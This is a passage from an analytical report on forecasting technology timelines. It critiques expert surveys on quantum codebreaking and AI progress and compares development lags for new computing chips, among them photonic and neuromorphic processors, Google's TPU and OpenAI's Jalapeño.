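Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, which studies risks to the financial sector, has published a yearly survey on quantum computers. These machines use quantum effects to process information, and a large, reliable one could break much of today's encryption. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the company evolutionQ run the survey. They ask specialists how likely it is that someone will build a machine that can factorise a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours, within periods from 5 to 30 years. This event is specific and checkable, but it is more like a laboratory demonstration than a market introduction because nobody has to sell the machine.

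For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) try to keep the people who answered in 2019 and approach others from a list of more than a hundred leading experts. Some don't reply, and others decline because they lack time or their employer's policy prevents it. In 2024, 32 people answered, 14 of whom had taken part every year. The description of the recruitment doesn't include the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it.

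The panel has shrunk from nearly fifty experts in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021* to 26 in the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives enough of the new answers to compare them with the previous year's.

| Chance of such a machine within ten years | Experts in 2024 | Experts in 2025 |
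|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 5 to 30% | 7 | 6 |
| About 50% (30 to 70%) | 5 | 7 |
| 70 to 95% | 3 | 4 |
| Over 95% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 26 |

The experts choose a category, so Mosca and Piani calculate two averages, one using the bottom of each category and one using the top. For the ten-year horizon, the averages were 19 and 34 per cent in 2024 and 28 and 49 per cent in 2025. The gap between the two averages reflects only the width of the categories and is not a margin of error. It would stay about as wide if a thousand experts answered in the same proportions.

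The averages also don't show how divided the panel is. In 2024 the median answer was in the category from 5 to 30 per cent, but ten experts answered about 50 per cent or more, which raised the mean. If the 32 experts had been a random sample, the range between the 11th and 22nd answers, ranked from lowest to highest, would have contained the wider field's median with 95 per cent confidence. That range runs from 1 to 30 per cent. The 22nd answer was the last one below 30 per cent, so the upper limit would have been 70 per cent if one expert had moved from the 5 to 30 per cent category to the next one up.

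Mosca and Piani also invited the panel to give exact percentages, and 12 of the 32 did. They treat those figures as secondary because the 12 did not cover the full range of views. The panel was already self-selected, and letting members choose whether to give percentages added a second round of self-selection.

#### How the answers have moved

The higher ten-year average was 27 per cent in 2022, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, and 31 per cent in 2023, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*. It rose to 34 per cent in 2024 and then jumped to 49. (The lower average rose from 19 to 28. Ivezic gives the 2024 figure as 14, which was in fact the higher average for five years.)

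Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, doubts that anyone can tell a jump like this from noise, because two or three people changing category can move the average of such a small panel. That particular explanation doesn't account for a jump this large. In a panel of 26, one person moving from "5 to 30" to "about 50" raises the higher average by 1.5 points, so three would raise it by less than 5.

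Two other effects matter more. The first is that "within ten years" meant by 2034 in the 2024 survey and by 2035 in the next one, so experts who had not changed their minds about any date should still have given higher answers. In 2024 the higher average was 34 per cent for ten years and 62 per cent for fifteen. A straight line between those two figures gives about 40 per cent for 2035, which accounts for 6 of the 15 percentage points.

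The panel also lost at least six people. If the six who left were the most sceptical and nobody else changed their views, the two averages with the later deadline would have been about 28 and 48 per cent, almost exactly the published 28 and 49. This is the most extreme case, and nothing suggests that the sceptics were the ones who left. The experts also had news to react to, including a demonstration by Google that error correction could make a stored quantum bit last longer. But we can't tell from the totals alone whether anyone became more optimistic. For that, we would need to compare only the people who answered both times. Mosca and Piani made that kind of comparison in 2024 and found that forecasts for a given calendar year were more consistent across surveys among the experts who had stayed on the panel.

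#### What the panel could not know

The 2025 survey also shows that a whole panel can be out of date at once. Its experts knew of a May 2025 estimate that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could perform the task, down from 20 million in 2019. Ivezic recounts that in the weeks around the report's release, another paper cut the figure to under 100,000, though on aggressive assumptions. The experts could not have accounted for a result that was still unpublished, and a larger panel would not have helped.

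Secret research is also a gap in the panel's knowledge. Most of the 22 experts who commented on it thought it could change the date by two years or more. Nobody on the 2025 panel was based in China, although the panel considered China the region most likely to challenge North America's lead within five years. Twelve of the 26 members worked in Europe and nine in North America.

Many of the experts are building quantum computers, and Mosca and Piani note that more of the academics now also have roles in companies. People who thought a large quantum computer impossible would have had little reason to enter the field. The survey's organisers also have a stake because evolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks, and the report declares this as a potential conflict of interest. That is a reason to read the table of answers before the summary, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

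A forecast from outside the panel gives later dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, uses models to estimate the chance of a codebreaking machine at about one in six by 2035, near 30 per cent by 2040 and about 60 per cent by 2050. The 2025 panel's averages were 51 to 70 per cent by about 2040, fifteen years ahead, so the two forecasts are roughly a decade apart. The panel may be optimistic because its members chose to work on quantum computers, or the models may leave out sudden advances that the experts consider likely. Nobody can say which forecast is closer, because the machine does not exist yet.

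### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that had almost no shortage of answers. In October 2023 the researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. The answers are now three years old, and the survey is more useful here for its methods than for the dates its respondents predicted.

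The researchers took several steps to limit volunteer bias. They offered a random 5 per cent of the list a $50 reward and another 5 per cent nothing. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered the money to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on AI risk less reason to respond, but it linked to the earlier surveys, so anyone curious could find out more.

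Afterwards they looked up public information on a random 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not.

- People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among those who replied as among those who did not.
- Women were 66 per cent as common.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person on the list.
- People in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average.

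The low response from industry suggests that developers are not always the keenest volunteers. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with the forecasts. One exception was education, as people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than others. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when such AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample.

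These checks are much better than those in most surveys, but they compare only careers and demographics. Two researchers with the same employer, country and citation count can disagree completely about AI, and the one with the stronger opinion may be the one who replies. When a survey asks for a probability, a 15 per cent response rate leaves the average answer uncertain by 85 percentage points in the worst case, and the 12 replies out of 60 left it uncertain by 80.

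The survey's size also did not correct errors that respondents shared. Grace and colleagues asked one random group when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

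The forecasts for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, and they were also more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The researchers don't know the cause. The two questions also differed in other ways, since only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations came after several about particular jobs. But if the two events are nearly the same, at least one of the forecasts is wrong by decades, however many people contributed to it.

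For the question about tasks, asking for a year instead of a probability cut the forecast time until a 50 per cent chance from 34 years to 17. An organiser with 12 experts could not reliably detect such an effect by splitting them into two groups of six.

Grace and colleagues warn that their confidence bands were narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because individual forecasts had moved closer together.

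### Checks for reading any panel

The following checks apply to a formal survey, to a few volunteers on a forum, and to the lead times given in AI governance reports for new chip security devices.

1. *Find the number invited.* Look for who drew up the list and how many people on it replied. If there was an open call, treat the answers as individual opinions and don't generalise from their average.
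2. *Count the answers to the question that matters.* People skip questions, and a survey with hundreds of respondents may have only a dozen answers about one device.
3. *Rank the answers.* Take the median and its interval, and compare the median with the mean. If they differ a lot, find out who gave the extreme answers and why.
4. *Check what a published range measures.* It may be the spread of opinion, the uncertainty about the average or just the width of the answer categories.
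5. *List what everyone had read.* Recalculate the effective number of experts with *r* at 0.2 and at 0.5. If one roadmap or press release lies behind most of the answers, use the higher value.
6. *Fill in the missing answers.* Give the people who did not reply a plausible but less favourable average and see whether the decision changes. If it does, contacting a few of them is worth more than recruiting new volunteers.
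7. *Separate the people with a stake.* Calculate the average with and without them, and look for checkable facts behind any difference.
8. *Compare trends fairly.* Use the same people and the same calendar deadline in both years.
9. *Look for a second wording.* If the organiser asked the question in only one form, allow for the possibility that another form would have given a very different date.
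10. *Note when the survey closed.* Check whether anything published since then would have changed most of the answers.

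## How long new kinds of computing chip have taken

Most of the lags described so far come from energy, aircraft and household goods. Earlier inventions in computing hardware are closer comparisons for an AI chip, but they differ in what was new about them. A *new physical device* depends on a component that factories do not yet make in volume, such as a transistor made of carbon instead of silicon. A *new architecture* arranges ordinary transistors in a new way.

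### Ten kinds of device

The table covers five devices that succeeded, two that stalled or stayed niche, and three whose outcome is still open.

- *FinFETs* are transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that leaks less current than a flat one.
- *Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography* prints very fine chip patterns with light of very short wavelength.
- *High-bandwidth memory* is a stack of memory chips that sits beside a processor.
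- *Magnetic memory* stores bits as directions of magnetisation.
- *Silicon photonic links* carry data between chips or machines as light.
- *Memristors* are resistors whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them.
- *Carbon-nanotube logic* uses transistors made from rolled-up sheets of carbon.
- *Analog in-memory chips* multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them, using the strength of electric currents.
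- *Neuromorphic chips* imitate the way brain cells signal to each other.
- *Photonic processors* calculate with light.

The dates are for commonly cited milestones and don't come from a systematic search like the one by Gross and colleagues. The table names who reached each milestone so that a forecaster can check the date before relying on it.

| Device | Laboratory demonstration | First product | Volume use | Years to product | Years to volume use |
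|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFETs | 1989 (Hitachi) | 2012 (Intel processors) | 2012 | 23 | 23 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 (NTT) | 2010 (ASML pre-production machine) | 2019 (TSMC, Samsung) | 24 | 33 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2007 (Samsung, earlier stacked memory) | 2015 (AMD graphics card) | 2016 (Nvidia data-centre chips) | 8 | 9 |
| Magnetic memory | 2000 (IBM, Motorola) | 2006 (Freescale) | No clear date | 6 | – |
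| Silicon photonic links | 2004 (Intel, one component) | 2007 (Luxtera cable) | 2016 (Intel) | 3 | 12 |
| Memristors | 2008 (HP) | 2013 (Panasonic, a related memory) | Niche | 5, or none | – |
| Carbon-nanotube logic | 1998 (single transistor) | None by 2019 | – | Over 21 | – |
| Analog in-memory chips | 2014 (IBM) | 2021 (Mythic) | Pending | 7 | – |
| Neuromorphic chips | 2014 (IBM) | 2021 (BrainChip kits) | Pending | 7 | – |
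| Photonic processors | 2017 (MIT) | 2025 to 2027, depending on the definition | Pending | 8 to 10 | – |

The five successes took between 3 and 24 years to reach the market, with a median of 8. The two slowest, FinFETs and EUV lithography, change how a factory makes transistors, so a chipmaker has to rebuild its manufacturing process around them. The other three are separate components that work alongside an ordinary processor. The difference in time between the two groups is large and has a plausible cause, but five cases are too few to establish a rule.

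Several start dates are open to dispute. In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated the version of the transistor that gave the FinFET its name, and counting from then cuts the lag from 23 years to 14. Intel's 2004 device was a modulator, which puts data onto a beam of light. A modulator is only one part of an optical link, so strictly 2004 does not count as a start date.

Whether memristor memory reached the market in 2013 depends on what counts as a memristor. HP and the memory maker Hynix planned to sell it by then but never did. Panasonic began selling a microcontroller with resistive memory that year, but engineers disagree about whether such memory is a memristor. Stanford researchers built a simple computer from 178 carbon nanotube transistors in 2013, and an MIT team built a processor with more than 14,000 in 2019, but both were research devices.

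The hypothetical chip in the running example has gone nine years without a product. Three of the devices in the table certainly had no product at that age: FinFETs, EUV lithography and nanotube logic. None of them had one by year 14 either, except the FinFET if its count starts in 1998. Three cases are too few to replace the earlier estimates, but they give no reason to raise them.

### Photonic processors from 2017 to 2026

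Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of stored numbers called weights. In 2017 Yichen Shen, Nicholas Harris and colleagues at MIT did this with light. Their silicon chip encoded the input numbers in laser beams and sent them through a mesh of 56 *interferometers*, which split and recombine pairs of beams in adjustable proportions. The proportions represented the weights, so the multiplication happened as the light passed through.

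The network had to recognise which of four vowels a person was saying. It was right 76.7 per cent of the time, against 91.7 per cent for the same network on an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer also had to simulate the step between the network's layers. The result was still influential, and its two lead researchers both founded companies: Harris founded Lightmatter and Shen founded Lightelligence.

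Photonic computing could also be given an earlier start date. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing*, list a silicon chip that multiplied matrices with tiny optical rings in 2012. Brunner, Shastri and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, trace the field's foundations to the 1980s and 1990s, and still call it primarily academic. The 2017 date suits a forecaster who starts counting when a chip runs a whole AI model and who allows help from a conventional computer.

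In 2025 Lightmatter reported that a new processor had run standard neural networks for recognising images, processing text and playing video games, with accuracy close to that of digital chips. But its design had moved away from the 2017 idea. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which light distributes the inputs across the chip, and electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results.

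#### The cost of converting signals

Computers store numbers digitally, as strings of ones and zeros. A photonic or analog chip represents each number as a physical quantity, such as the brightness of a beam or the strength of a current. Every input must therefore pass through a digital-to-analog converter, and every output through an analog-to-digital one. A photonic chip must also turn electrical signals into light and back. These steps take power and space, possibly much more than the multiplication itself.

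A larger matrix needs fewer conversions per multiplication. Multiplying *N* inputs by an *N* × *N* matrix takes *N*² multiplications but only about 2*N* conversions, which is about 2 multiplications per conversion with 4 inputs and 64 with 128 inputs.

Light losses, however, favour smaller meshes. In the design that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues analysed, a beam crosses up to *N* + 1 interferometers in a mesh with *N* inputs. They assume that each interferometer loses 0.23 decibels, or about 5 per cent of the light. A mesh with 4 inputs then passes 77 per cent of the light along its longest path. With 64 inputs, a size that Lightmatter has built, the figure is 3 per cent, and with 128 it is about 0.1 per cent. The remaining light is also divided among the *N* outputs. A stronger laser can compensate, but the power it needs grows exponentially with the size of the mesh.

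Higher precision adds to the difficulty because each extra bit doubles the number of brightness levels a converter has to tell apart, and finer resolution uses more power.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues simulated three fully photonic designs and compared them with two chips that companies have built. The figures are in trillions of operations per second per watt.

| Chip or design | Efficiency | Basis |
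|---|---|---|
| IBM Hermes (analog, electronic) | 9.76 | Built |
| Lightmatter (light and electronics) | 0.81 | Built |
| Optical rings | Up to 15 | Simulated |
| Interferometer mesh | Up to 10 | Simulated |
| Photonic crossbar | Up to 0.4 | Simulated |

IBM's electronic chip, Hermes, was 12 times as efficient as Lightmatter's partly optical chip. Several of the researchers work at IBM, so an independent measurement would be welcome. Lightmatter's chip returned a single result much faster, in 1 to 10 billionths of a second compared with 127 for Hermes. The upper limits for photonic designs come from simulations that the researchers call optimistic.

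Eliminating the time and energy spent on multiplication would not remove the main bottleneck in running a language model, which is fetching weights from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) shows that while a model generates its answer, the chip spends most of its time waiting for those weights. Fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a calculation on the processor takes only a few. Optical arithmetic is more useful while a model processes the user's prompt, because the chip can then reuse each weight many times.

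#### Where photonic processors stand in late 2026

By its own account, the German company Q.ANT has gone furthest towards selling a photonic processor. Q.ANT (2026) says it was founded in 2018 and in 2025 installed the first commercial photonic processor in a working supercomputing centre, the Leibniz centre near Munich. But when it announced an agreement with the cloud provider IONOS in May 2026, Q.ANT (2026) described IONOS as its first commercial customer and the earlier installations as research deployments.

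IONOS had started a pilot by late November, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026). The pilot is partly meant to test whether the hardware is reliable in an ordinary cloud data centre. Astera's *Немецкая Q.ANT показала фотонный процессор для ускорения ИИ* reports that Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems in the second half of 2027.

So the date of market introduction could be 2025, 2026 or 2027. Under the definition used here, 2026 is right only if IONOS paid for its machines and other customers could order the same ones. None of the three dates marks reliable deployment.

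Q.ANT's energy figures need similar care. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) mentions power savings of up to 90 times per workload. The tests it reports from the Leibniz centre found a sixfold energy saving, but this was relative to the company's own first-generation chip. When the processor ran an image-generating model in June, Q.ANT (2026) stated a target of 30 times the efficiency of classical processors, for the photonic circuit alone. By November, Q.ANT claimed a four- to fivefold saving for a whole system, including ordinary processors. Chief executive Michael Förtsch stressed that this came from a simulation and that nobody had yet shown it on real hardware.

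He also said Q.ANT was ready to take an order for 100,000 processors but was not sure its suppliers could deliver them. The chips use an old 90-nanometre process that many factories already run, so the uncertainty is more about making enough chips than about making their features small enough.

Lumai, a British company, sends light through open space instead of along channels in a chip. Lumai (2026) says its server runs language models with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in real time, using digital circuits for control and optics for the main arithmetic. In April 2026 customers could get the server for evaluation, but not as an ordinary purchase. Patel and Singh conclude that photonic and neuromorphic computing are not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest AI models.

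#### The turn towards optical links

Several photonics companies have also applied their skills to moving data between processors. A large AI model runs on many processors that constantly exchange data, and copper wires carry fast signals only a short distance. Tom's Hardware's *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* describes this traffic as a growing bottleneck. Regular switches convert light to electricity and back at every hop, while an optical circuit switch passes the light straight through.

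Harris's company, Lightmatter, is part of this shift. In May it announced a laser module for connecting groups of a thousand or more AI processors (Lightmatter, 2026). PsiQuantum, founded to build quantum computers, has a laboratory switch with 8 ports, while Google's switch has 136.

Optical links are probably easier to sell than optical processors because a link only has to distinguish a few levels of brightness, whereas an analog calculation needs many. Data that travels any distance by fibre has to be converted to light anyway, so an optical link adds no extra conversion. It is also close to a direct replacement for a copper link, because customers don't need to rewrite their AI software.

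New versions of a chip technology still take time to sell in volume. Silicon photonic cables went on sale in 2007, but OpenLight, whose platform builds the lasers into the chip, did not receive the first volume orders for these chips until March 2026 (OpenLight, 2026).

### Neuromorphic chips from TrueNorth to Hala Point

An ordinary AI chip calculates at every tick of a clock, even when it is multiplying by zero. In a neuromorphic chip, artificial neurons add up incoming signals and send a brief pulse, or *spike*, when the total passes a threshold. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* explains that a neuron with no input uses almost no energy, and that the chip saves more energy by storing each connection's strength beside the neuron that uses it.

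IBM's TrueNorth chip, announced in 2014, had a million spiking neurons and 256 million connections, and drew about 70 milliwatts while analysing video. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory bought a 16-chip system for $1 million in 2016, but a wider market did not follow. Manufacturing was not the obstacle, because TrueNorth was a digital chip that Samsung made on an existing 28-nanometre process. IBM's later NorthPole chip, published in 2023, kept memory close to the arithmetic circuits but dropped the spiking neurons.

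Intel's first Loihi chip appeared in 2017 with about 130,000 neurons, and Loihi 2 followed in 2021 with up to a million. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion neurons, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories. Pereira (2024) called it Intel's largest neuromorphic computer in *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?*. Hala Point had about a thousand times as many neurons as TrueNorth, but it was still a research machine.

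Difficulty with training and limited savings on some tasks probably explain more of the delay than the hardware does. The usual way of training a neural network makes many small adjustments, which is awkward when a neuron either fires or does not. The savings also depend on most neurons being idle, as they are when a camera watches an empty room. A language model keeps much more of its network busy, so the savings are smaller.

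The chips have sold for tasks that suit them. BrainChip offers its Akida processor for recognising spoken keywords, detecting objects and spotting faults in machines. In *Heterogeneous Computing in Space*, Tapson (2026), the company's chief development officer, promotes it for spacecraft, where power is scarce. His promotion of the chip is not evidence that spacecraft operators depend on it.

Neuromorphic chips look much further from use in data centres, where TechTarget considers them unlikely to replace graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips). In December 2026, *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. By then Intel had been making Loihi chips for nine years. The lag for neuromorphic hardware is therefore about 7 years for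 small sensing devices and more than 12 for large AI models.

### Google's tensor processor

Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU) took far less time. By Google's account, its engineers designed, tested and installed the chip in 15 months, and it was working in the company's data centres in 2015.

The TPU arranged existing kinds of parts in a new way. It held 65,536 small digital multipliers in a square grid, each passing its results to its neighbours, so the chip seldom had to access memory. Computer scientists had described such grids, called systolic arrays, in the late 1970s. The chip could be made with an established 28-nanometre process. Google reported that it ran the company's neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs of the time.

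The 15 months run from the start of the project to the chip's use inside Google, which is a different measure from the other lags here. The first TPU has no market introduction date because Google did not sell it, though outside customers could rent a later version from 2018. Google also wrote the software and was its own customer, which removed several of the usual delays. The design has lasted, and Patel and Singh date its seventh generation to November 2025. They also note that GPUs still account for about 80 per cent of revenue from AI chips.

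RISC processors, which use a small set of simple instructions, had a similar history. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) dates Stanford's research on them to 1981–1984, and the release of a processor by the company that grew out of it to 1985. Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers into a local network, was invented in 1974 and took seven years to reach its first product.

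The TPU and TrueNorth came out within about a year of each other, and both used 28-nanometre digital technology. The TPU sped up neural networks that Google was already running at large scale, whereas TrueNorth needed networks that few people knew how to train. An established manufacturing process makes a short lag possible, but someone must also have a use for the chip.

New physical devices also compete with digital chips that keep improving. Google rated its first TPU at 92 trillion operations per second with a maximum power of 75 watts, or about 1.2 trillion operations per second per watt. Ten years later, Lightmatter's photonic processor reached 0.81 trillion per watt, though it worked with more precise numbers.

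The chip in the running example has gone nine years without a product. If it depends on a new physical device, that wait is not unusual, since FinFETs and EUV lithography both took more than 20 years. If it is a new arrangement of ordinary transistors, a factory could have made it years ago, so weak demand is the likelier explanation.

### The 30-year rule

A popular rule of thumb, which goes back to the computer scientist Bill Buxton, is that computing prototypes take about 30 years to reach wide use. *The Long Nose of Innovation* (Buxton, 2008) traces the computer mouse from its first construction in about 1965 to a commercial workstation in 1980 and near-universal use with Windows 95. Buxton called this 30-year wait "more typical than surprising".

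The figure is less certain than the rule suggests. Buxton also wrote that technologies that had grown from a first idea into billion-dollar industries typically took 20 years to do so, and that 30 was "not at all unusual". Buxton's later column, *S&T policy and the Long Nose*, gives 20 years as the time to reach a billion dollars in revenue.

His sample also has survivorship bias. *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008), a Computing Research Association commentary, traces the chart behind his figures to a 1995 report on nine billion-dollar computing sectors that had drawn on federally supported research.

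The measured lag also depends on the end event. RISC is one of Buxton's 30-year examples, but the first processor derived from Stanford's RISC project was on sale within five years of the project's start. A rule that measures from the first idea to a large industry is therefore little help in predicting when a chip will first be sold. The start event matters too, since the TPU took 15 months from the start of Google's project but more than 35 years from the first systolic arrays.

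#### Timothy Lee's forecast for self-driving cars

The journalist Timothy Lee applied the rule in a July 2013 article on the death of Douglas Engelbart, one of the inventors of the computer mouse. Lee dated the first car that could drive itself over long distances to 2005, and predicted commercial self-driving cars in the 2020s and wide adoption in the 2030s. The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag* and Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* both quote the forecast.

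The first half came true. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in 2026, according to *Waymo*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that the service covered 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives regulators' data showing 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day.

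Wide adoption is still some way off. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, while Uber handles more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The deadline for the second half of Lee's forecast is the end of 2039.

Lee's forecast did better than Google's own. Popular Science (2013) reported that Google expected to release its self-driving technology in 2018. Waymo started a paid service that December, but most of the cars had safety drivers. However, Lee's ten-year window was much easier to hit than a single year.

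Lee's forecast depended heavily on his choice of 2005 as the start date. Nextgov's *The Secret History of Self-Driving Cars* (2014) describes vans that drove themselves at a Munich university and at Carnegie Mellon well before the robot races of 2004 and 2005, and the *Popular Science* timeline credits Japanese researchers with the first truly autonomous car in 1977. Counting thirty years from 1977 would have put wide adoption in 2007, and counting from the vans of the mid-1980s would have put it in about 2016. Lee picked the start date that produced a sensible answer, perhaps because he knew how far the technology still had to go in 2013.

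Kevin Drum, who quoted Lee in Mother Jones, reached a similar date without using the rule. He argued that a driverless car needs a lot of cheap computing power, and guessed that such power was about a decade away.

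## Deciding whether lags from other fields apply to AI chips

A forecaster who applies lags from energy or aerospace to AI chips assumes that technologies in different fields mature at similar speeds. Researchers have seldom tested this assumption directly.

### A test on aerospace and nuclear technologies

In 2012, Crépin and colleagues wanted to add data from the US Department of Energy to NASA's small set of step times. They first compared the two fields to find out whether both sets could share one model.

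The nuclear data covered 25 technologies for stabilising weapons materials that were still in production when the Cold War ended. The records did not use technology readiness levels (TRLs). Each technology had separate scores for its process, equipment, facilities and safety approval, running from 10 (no solution yet) to 0 (in use). The researchers converted these scores in four steps:

1. They matched the levels whose definitions clearly agreed. Scores of 10, 9 and 8 became TRLs 1, 2 and 3, and a score of 0 became level 7.
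2. They divided the scores from 7 to 1 among levels 4, 5 and 6. The definitions did not settle where to draw the lines, so they tried several divisions.
3. They combined each technology's converted scores into a single level. They could take the lowest score, the highest or one of several averages, and round up or down. They tried 33 methods in all.
4. They calculated how long the nuclear technologies took from level 5 to 7 and from level 6 to 7. They then compared these times with NASA's, using one test of means, one of medians and one of rankings.

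The method they chose leaves out facilities and safety. It takes the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards the lower value) of the process and equipment scores and rounds down. For example, one system for packaging nuclear material scored 4 for process and 3 for equipment in September 1991. Both scores convert to level 5. The system went into operation in September 1993, so it took two years to get from level 5 to level 7.

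With this method, the tests showed no significant difference between the fields. Crépin and colleagues concluded that development takes the same time in both, and suggested that the same models, and even the same data, could be used for other industries.

Their evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same population. The researchers took a high p-value as a sign of a good conversion and discarded methods with low ones, so they chose their method partly because it made the two fields look alike. They also considered how many usable records each method produced and how stable its results were, but neither can show that a conversion is correct.

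Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two groups are the same, as Crépin and colleagues acknowledge, and small samples make it weaker. For the step from level 6 to 7, they had 12 times from NASA and only three from the nuclear projects. Pairing each nuclear time with each NASA time gives 36 comparisons, and the ranking test reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold only if the same group has the longer time in at least 32 of them. If nuclear technologies took twice as long over this step, and their times varied about as much as NASA's, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five with samples of this size.

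The lags in the two fields also ended at different points. A nuclear technology reached level 7 when it went into operation, while a NASA technology reached it when a prototype worked in its real environment. The nuclear systems were one-off prototypes, so the comparison doesn't cover volume production, where many chips would still need years of work. Crépin and colleagues also used the word "comparable" loosely. In the slides for their talk, they applied it to Ford's voice controls and GPS, which took 16 and 11.7 years to get from level 3 to level 9.

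So the test gives a forecaster little reason either to borrow lags from other fields or to reject them. It makes more sense to look at what caused those lags and whether the same causes apply to AI chips.

### Why AI hardware could arrive sooner

OpenAI's first processor, Jalapeño, has several advantages for quick deployment that an aircraft part or a power station lacks. It runs trained language models, which is called *inference*. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom and sent the design to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nobody had to build a new kind of factory. OpenAI will also be the only user, so its engineers could design for models they already knew, and it didn't have to persuade an outside customer to switch.

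Large buyers can give a new chip a market almost immediately. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) plan to start installing Jalapeño in 2026, in data centres that draw gigawatts of power. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025. Unlike most developers of wind turbines, a company with a budget of that size can pay for several designs at once, or reserve factory capacity before a chip is proven.

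Product cycles are short too. Patel and Singh note that the main vendors now release AI chips roughly once a year. Companies work on several generations at once, so a chip can take longer than a year to develop. But a component that misses one generation may go into the next a year later, whereas an aircraft maker may not start a new design for a decade or more.

Some new chips might also be ready substitutes, meaning they could use existing buildings, power supplies and programs. Bento and Wilson's data weakly supported the idea that such technologies become established faster. A chip that requires customers to rewrite their software would not be a ready substitute, even if it fits into existing servers.

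### What AI has done to chip design time

AI help with design is the newest reason to expect shorter lags, and the most direct evidence for it is again Jalapeño. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says the chip went from its first *register-transfer-level* (RTL) code to *tape-out* in nine months. RTL code describes what a digital circuit does at each tick of its clock, and tape-out is when designers send the finished design for manufacture. Ho says this used to take 18 months to two years, so the saving would be 9 to 15 months. OpenAI credits its own AI models with speeding up the work.

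The length of a lag depends on the start date chosen. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 and get about 16 months to tape-out. That figure and the nine-month figure can both be right, but a forecaster who compares one company's nine months with another company's count from first hiring will greatly overstate what AI contributed.

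The published dates also leave it unclear how much of the design involved AI. Ho says that "that work" began in November 2025 and that the first chips were coming online in May 2026. Those dates are six months apart, which is too short for nine months of design followed by manufacture. He may have meant that the team started using AI coding tools in November, in which case roughly two-thirds of the design period had already passed.

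No one designed the same chip without AI for comparison. The team was experienced and chose the easier option in several places, such as avoiding three-dimensional circuit stacking and optical links inside the chip's package. It chose an established AMD model for the ordinary processors that manage Jalapeño because Nvidia's newer one was less mature, as Ho explains in Tom’s Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*. The team used the industry's standard software for the final checks before tape-out because it had no real alternative.

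Chip teams could also move quickly before language models existed. Google was using its first TPU 15 months after starting work on it, though the chip was made with an older and simpler manufacturing process. AI probably saved OpenAI some months, but we can't tell from this case how many.

#### From faster code to a finished chip

*Design Conductor* (2026) describes an AI agent that took a processor design as far as the layout a factory needs. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that an improved version had designed an inference accelerator in 80 hours. The 80 hours cover only the design, and an error found later can still force the designers to change it and pay for new *masks*, the stencils that carry the pattern onto the silicon.

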